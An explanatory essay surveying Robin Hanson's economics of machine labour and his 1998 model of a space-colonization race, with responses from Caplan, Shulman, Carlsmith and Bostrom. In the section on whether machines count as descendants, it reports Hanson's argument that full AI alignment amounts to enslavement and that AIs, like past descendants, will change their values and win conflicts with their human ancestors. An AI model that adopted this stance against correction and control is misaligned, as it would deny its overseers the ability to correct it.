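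Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. If the share drops from 60 to 50 percent, wages rise as long as output per worker grows by more than 20 percent. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, calculate the labor share at which wages are highest and estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are still above it. More automation should therefore raise wages there for now. Once the share falls below that level, more automation would lower wages, which fits Hanson's prediction of a long rise followed by a fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also models both outcomes, with automation raising wages when AI complements labor and lowering them when AI is a perfect substitute.

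### Living on capital

In Hanson's model, income per human may grow rapidly even while wages collapse, if humans keep a constant fraction of all capital, perhaps including a claim on machine workers' wages.

Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year from her job and $1,000 from investments when machine workers arrive. In Hanson's 45 percent example, her annual wage ten years later is about $1,600. If her investments have kept pace with the economy, they pay about $90,000 a year. A neighbor with the same job and no investments has only the $1,600 wage.

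The model doesn't ensure that humans keep their share. To do so, they would have to reinvest as much of their income as other owners do, and in 1994 Hanson had expected their share of wealth to shrink. But with output growing at 45 percent a year, the human share could shrink by nearly a third every year without lowering income per person. Restrepo likewise argues that even if land and other resources stay scarce, the total of wages and returns on those resources would rise. A farmer who owns her fields would benefit from this, but one who rents them might not.

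Hanson has since become more definite about wages. In *AI is Acceleration*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that once AIs can do nearly all human work, he expects human wages to fall to what AIs need to subsist, well below what humans need. He recommends that people insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs.

After a conversation with Hanson in May 2011, Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib (2011) that they agreed almost completely. Both expected wages to fall to subsistence for humans and robots, while humans lived well on their land, capital and many robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who had argued that growing populations become richer.

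The blogger Matthew Yglesias replied in *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, on ThinkProgress, that this meant plenty for capital and subsistence for labor, as Karl Marx had predicted. Yglesias agreed with Marx that socialism was the solution. Caplan answered, again on Econlib (2011), that owners would resist losing their property, possibly to the point of civil war. He also thought redistribution unnecessary, because in such a productive economy even token assets would make a person rich, and a little charity would support anyone who had none. One reader objected that people without land would face exorbitant rents. If so, token assets would be enough only if their value kept up with housing costs.

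### Whether machines count as descendants

Caplan and Hanson agreed about the economy but described it in opposite terms. Hanson had written that the few future humans who weren't robots might live well, but most creatures recognizably descended from us would consume little more than subsistence. Caplan restated this as good news for humans, who would be greatly outnumbered by poor machines.

If there were a thousand machines for every human, and each human consumed a hundred times as much as a machine, the average human would be rich, but average consumption across humans and machines together would be only about 10 percent above a machine's. Caplan noted that if robots feel nothing, their low wages matter no more than a toaster's. In 2016 he added on Econlib that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90 percent of the industrial world's financial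 assets.

Hanson has since defended counting the machines. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that AIs are literally our descendants, and that people who see them as invading aliens are making an evolutionary mistake. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behavior of a person and that person's descendants, and he thinks most such human genes have long been cultural. AIs inherit them when people train them to value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty. He compares fear of AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because space settlers would one day outnumber those who stayed. He wants AIs to be free to adapt and choose what they become, and he describes full alignment with human wishes as permanent enslavement or mind control.

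*Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, another post on his blog, defines a descendant as any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it, and that tends to produce more things like itself. Under this definition, a novel can be its author's descendant, and a pebble can be the descendant of another pebble that knocked it along. Hanson says the descendants most worth supporting are those that inherit many of our features, need our help, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do well on these criteria.

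Hanson defines "descendant" so broadly that being one gives nobody much reason to care about a thing, so his case depends on the test. One reader objected that people care about particular humans and about traits humans share, and rarely about descendants as such. People worried about AI also dispute that AIs would do little harm to our other descendants, meaning future humans. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's criticism as follows: AIs are no more likely than future humans to commit murder or to have worthless values, so fearing them more is mere partiality toward one's own group. The essay treats the claim about likelihood as the crucial step.

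Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) summarizes one of their main arguments, that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that descendants have always changed their values, often against their ancestors' wishes, and have eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with them. He expects AIs to do the same, and says that preventing it would require ancestors to have unprecedented power over their descendants. This view makes AI less of an exception in history, but it offers little reassurance to humans who are counting on AIs to respect their property.

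In the same post, Hanson says we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. This doesn't answer Caplan's comparison with a toaster. An AI could inherit human culture and satisfy Hanson's definition of a descendant without feeling anything, as a novel does.

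## "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998): the race for unclaimed stars

Astronomers who wondered why no aliens had visited Earth often guessed at how advanced societies behave. In 1984 Michael Papagiannis expected that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive, and that they would fill the galaxy with "highly ethical and spiritual" societies. Carl Sagan and William Newman assumed that long-lived civilizations would stop growing in population. Hanson wanted to replace such guesses with economics, so he asked what colonists would do if nobody controlled them and each star went to whoever reached it first.

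### Seeds, oases and the speed of the front

A "seed" in Hanson's model is anything that can land at an "oasis", such as a star, and build a colony from what it finds there. The colony grows and then launches seeds toward oases farther out. The model assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that technology has stopped improving. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, because enforcers would have to get there first. Colonies decide how long to grow and how fast, sturdy and numerous to make their seeds. Their values vary enough at the start that some choose differently from others.

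Hanson measures a colony's success by its generational growth, G, the number of its seeds that he expects to survive the trip:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the resources a colony has for launching seeds and C is the amount each seed requires, so the colony launches R/C seeds. A is mortality, the number of seeds launched for each one that survives the flight. A colony can raise G by waiting longer, which increases R, or by aiming at closer oases, which reduces A, but both slow its lineage down.

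Suppose a colony takes 100 years to build 1,000 seeds, which fly at half the speed of light. Nine out of ten seeds fail in every five light-years of flight. If the colony aims at oases 10 light-years away, 10 seeds survive and the lineage advances 10 light-years every 120 years. A rival colony aims 15 light-years away. Only one of its seeds survives, but its lineage advances 15 light-years every 130 years, which is over a third faster. The first lineage has far more descendants, but they keep arriving at oases that the rival has already passed.

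Colonists at the front whose G is above 1 can give up some growth for speed and pull ahead, and those whose G stays below 1 die out. The colonists who remain at the front must therefore travel at the greatest average speed a lineage can sustain. Their G is exactly 1, so on average only one of an oasis's seeds survives to found a new colony.

Because so many seeds fail, protecting them is extremely valuable. Hanson works this out for constant mortality, meaning that a seed faces the same risk in every light-year. If a flight has 12 stretches and each destroys nine seeds in ten, it takes a trillion plain seeds for one to get through. Making seeds twice as penetrating is like halving the flight to six stretches, so a million seeds are enough. Doubling again is like leaving three stretches, which takes a thousand seeds. The number of seeds needed is A = e^(bx), where x is distance and b is the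 rate of loss, so halving b turns A into its square root. In this example, colonists at the front would spend up to a million times as much on a seed twice as penetrating as a plain one.

If mortality is constant, colonists at the front also wait to launch until growth at their oasis starts to slow. Hanson applied this to our solar system. If the first colonists already had the values that the race selects for, they would not leave in earnest until economic growth, which has tended to speed up over history, began to slow.

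### The wildfire and what it leaves behind

Random delays eventually make most colonists fall behind, and most of the colonized universe ends up far behind the front. The stragglers' behavior there depends on their preferences, which Hanson assumes are the same as their ancestors'. They therefore value a new colony for the chance that its descendants will get closer to the front.

Stragglers stay longer at each oasis than the leaders do, accept poorer oases as the good ones fill up, and put more resources into finding out which are still empty. But they will not stay where growth is too slow, and if launching seeds has used up an oasis's best resources, anyone left there wants to leave as soon as possible. They will wait indefinitely for investments whose returns keep up with the moving wave, but they see no value in a lasting civilization that stays in one place.

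Hanson compares colonization to a wildfire that turns easy kindling into charcoal and ash but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. A sapling that escaped by chance would have few competitors in a large, quiet region, and Earth could be such a sapling. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that local matter intercepts less than 1 percent of their light. Colonists who used everything would intercept far more, but collecting most of a star's light may take too long to interest colonists in a hurry.

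If a wave did pass this way, astronomers should be able to find a "wall" of fresh colonization at some distance. Resources suited to rapid growth should also be scarcer nearby than ordinary physics would predict, with garbage such as old mines and seed launchers where those resources used to be. Failed seeds and exhaust might remain too. When Hanson announced the paper, he said the model predicted large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds.

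The wall is a weak test, because it could be very far away if the wave passed long ago. The missing resources would be a better test, though astronomers would first need to know how fast the best possible technology could grow on each kind of material. Hanson also acknowledged that nothing in the sky is puzzling if civilizations that colonize space are rare enough.

Hanson considered slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in the model. Colonists with different values could follow the first wave and live on what it had ignored. If they started from the same place and moved at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed, they would have covered less than half its volume, since 0.79 cubed is about a half. A faster second wave would have refilled most of the region. He also left risk aversion, drifting values and property rights to later research.

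People on the Extropians list noticed the same gap. When one of them asked where the artifacts were, Hanson replied that colonists might not stay long enough to build visible ones. Another member objected that mutations would produce squatters who stayed. Hanson found this plausible, but he had not modeled it and did not know how much mutation to expect.

Hanson's 2008 book chapter about our descendants in a million years, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, gave those who stay behind a much larger role than the 1998 paper did. Leaving a few colonists behind takes so few resources that selection works against it only weakly. Those few could develop their oasis and then send seeds to the abandoned oases around it until the whole region was full. Invaders would find them too hard to conquer, so the settlers' aims, whatever they were, could shape the region for a long time.

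This version leaves much more room for lives unrelated to the race, but it undermines the 1998 explanation of why the sky seems quiet, because a refilled region should not look empty. Hanson suggested that the settlers might go unseen because they are hiding from powerful weapons.

### Grabby aliens

In 2021 Hanson and three coauthors explained the silence differently. They called a civilization "grabby" if it expands quickly, visibly changes the regions it takes and prevents new civilizations from arising there. In their account, grabby aliens have not reached us yet, whereas in the 1998 paper the colonists may have already come and gone.

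We don't see grabby aliens because they travel almost as fast as the light that would reveal them. Suppose they start expanding a billion light-years away at 90 percent of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, their light takes a billion years to reach us, and they arrive only 111 million years after it. At half the speed of light, we could watch them coming for a billion years. An empty sky is therefore less surprising if grabby aliens expand very fast. Hanson and his coauthors also used the idea to explain why humanity has appeared so early in the history of the universe. By the time much later civilizations could have arisen, others will already have taken their planets.

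### Whether the race is a waste

"Burning the Cosmic Commons" does not say whether this future is good. Its title and imagery suggest waste, since a commons is a resource, like a shared pasture, that people overuse because nobody owns it. But the colonists at the front get what they want from the stars they burn, so this is waste only to those who had other plans for the stars, such as the people who sent out the first seeds.

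In the 2008 chapter, colonists at the front spend little on luxuries that would slow them down, and they ignore what happens to an oasis once their seeds have left. Hanson thought their lives would be as hard as those of most wild animals and most humans in history, but that they could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in them. He wrote that he was neither praising this future nor warning against it, and that whether it attracted or repelled him would depend on the realistic alternatives. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants.

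Hanson came closer to a verdict on the race in an online discussion of his post *Expand vs fight in social justice, fertility, bioconservatism, & AI risk* (2019). A reader compared it to the Homestead Acts, under which the US government gave land to settlers, and said the Acts had caused a wasteful rush. Hanson answered that early settlers also built things that helped later ones, so it is hard to say whether they came too soon. But his space race involves little innovation or shared infrastructure, and he agreed that its colonists do seem to expand too fast.

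### Could anyone enforce property rights?

Wei Dai, a programmer on the Extropians list, suggested that with perfect property rights people could divide up the stars before leaving home, so each colonist could plan without racing the others. Hanson replied that the difficulty was catching "sooners", a name for settlers who slipped into Oklahoma before the government opened it. Law-abiding colonists would travel more slowly than the greatest sustainable speed, so a sooner could get ahead of them. Anyone trying to catch the sooner would have to travel faster than a lineage can sustain, and fewer pursuers would survive in each generation. If one in ten survives each generation and the chase takes six generations, a million pursuers must set out for one to arrive. The number of pursuers needed grows roughly exponentially with the sooner's lead.

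Dai thought other colonists could stigmatize the descendants of violators and attack them whenever they met. Hanson objected that colonists would have to treat every probe that could not prove its ancestry as an outlaw, and that outlaws who stayed ahead might not care. In another reply, Dai imagined large regions of related colonists who respected one another's claims. These colonists would race only along their regions' borders and might leave the interiors relatively untouched. Dai suggested this could also explain why we see no colonization wave. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said finding out would require a model.

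Hanson left out property rights because without them he could predict the colonists' behavior from selection alone. If rights can change behavior, the outcome depends on what colonists value, and he wasn't sure how to predict that. So if Dai was right about enforcement, the model would lose its main advantage over the astronomers' guesses.

### Longer jumps and fewer generations

Hanson's colonists hop from oasis to oasis, so selection acts on them over many generations. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who had debated uploads with Hanson, and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg argue that a civilization could skip most of these hops. Their colonists dismantle Mercury in 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. With about six hours of the swarm's energy, they could launch two probes toward each of some 760 million galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light.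 Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that builds whatever it needs on arrival.

Reaching a distant galaxy takes few more resources than reaching a near one, because the probe just coasts for longer. Nearly every star would then be within two or three generations of the original launch. Selection would have much less opportunity to produce colonists who care only about speed, and central control would be easier.

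How far colonists can spread depends partly on how dangerous long flights are. In a 2008 chapter, Hanson assumes that no seed can cross a million light-years quickly and reliably in a single voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that intergalactic space is so empty that two probes per galaxy would be enough at 80 percent of the speed of light, and forty at 99 percent. They consider their dust estimate one of their most vulnerable assumptions, and say that ten times as many large particles would make it hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. If long jumps do work, the lack of any sign of aliens is more puzzling, because colonists from millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now.

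Rival groups could still race each other even if colonization took only a few generations. Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that if both sides can see each other's actions, the one with more resources wins by sending faster probes to the same targets. A weaker group may still win by surprise. In one of his examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would need 361 years by the direct route, but arrives after 214 years if it gathers resources near home first.

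Sandberg found that even very fast expansion uses only a small part of the space it opens up. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can go, so more energy eventually stops helping. He made an exception for competitors who have reached that limit and keep launching more probes to raise their chances of winning, which could consume any amount of resources.

A participant in another online debate described such a contest with a small model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to the resources each burns. Each does best by burning half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy equally and end up with three-quarters of a galaxy each, but each could have had a whole galaxy if neither had burned anything. Critics in that debate doubted that burning more would win a larger share once probes traveled close to the speed of light.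 The reply was that a player could still send more ships.

### Racing first and living well later

Carl Shulman, who writes about the far future, argues that a civilization with good values need not lose the race. He imagines two neighboring civilizations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand just as fast and turn to creating happy lives once little is left to claim.

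The only extra weight their probes must carry is the instruction to do so. A probe already needs a vast store of information, so Shulman guesses that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the random delays along the way. In an endless universe even this small handicap would eventually decide the race, but cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach before it matters. Error-correcting codes could keep the instruction intact.

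Hanson agreed that a group that controlled much of the initial frontier could end up with much of whatever was left unburned. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and touch only those oases too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient. His argument still requires someone to launch such probes early and in large numbers, and whatever both sides burn while racing would still be lost.

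In a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that people often confuse. Racers who would all rather slow down can try to make a deal, but locusts enjoy burning resources, so no slower race would appeal to them. Carlsmith worried that locusts might gain an edge by using up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which a civilization that wanted to live in that galaxy would not do. But he doubted that a universe of locusts would be worthless, because building spaceships requires intelligence and consciousness might come with it. One reader thought settled regions could probably defend themselves against locusts and put the expected loss from leaving locusts alone at about 20 percent of the future's value.

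### Bostrom's singleton

In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) is much less willing to trust competition. He describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organization while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. In one extreme case, digital minds lose conscious experience because it does not help them compete economically. If this happened before Shulman's Eudaimonians launched their probes, they could not recover, because nobody would be left who wanted to give the probes the instruction.

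Bostrom thinks that under some conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help future minds spread. A singleton, the single world authority that Hughes praised, could carry out such a policy, though Bostrom says in *What is a singleton?* (2006) that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Carlsmith also thinks the best futures would require some limits on competition, at least against locusts, but he fears that the necessary control could become totalitarian or end learning and growth.

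In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi treats Hanson's space race as an example of an "evolutionary future", one that competition produces and that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which spread because farmers could feed larger populations and take land from hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. A world government or strong agreements between independent powers could prevent such a future. If defense were much easier than attack, each community could also ignore the competition and live as it liked. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson assumes that colonists have this defensive advantage once they have settled an oasis, but the advantage does not help them reach empty oases first.

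Any agreement or government would also have to come early. Sandberg warns that groups spreading over large distances lose the ability to enforce rules on one another, so bad rules, or none, at the start could cause enormous waste. Hanson's chapter argues that while the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, richer and more advanced ships can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once that growth slows and enough colonists with different aims are far enough away, threats and rewards from home can no longer reach the front in time to matter.
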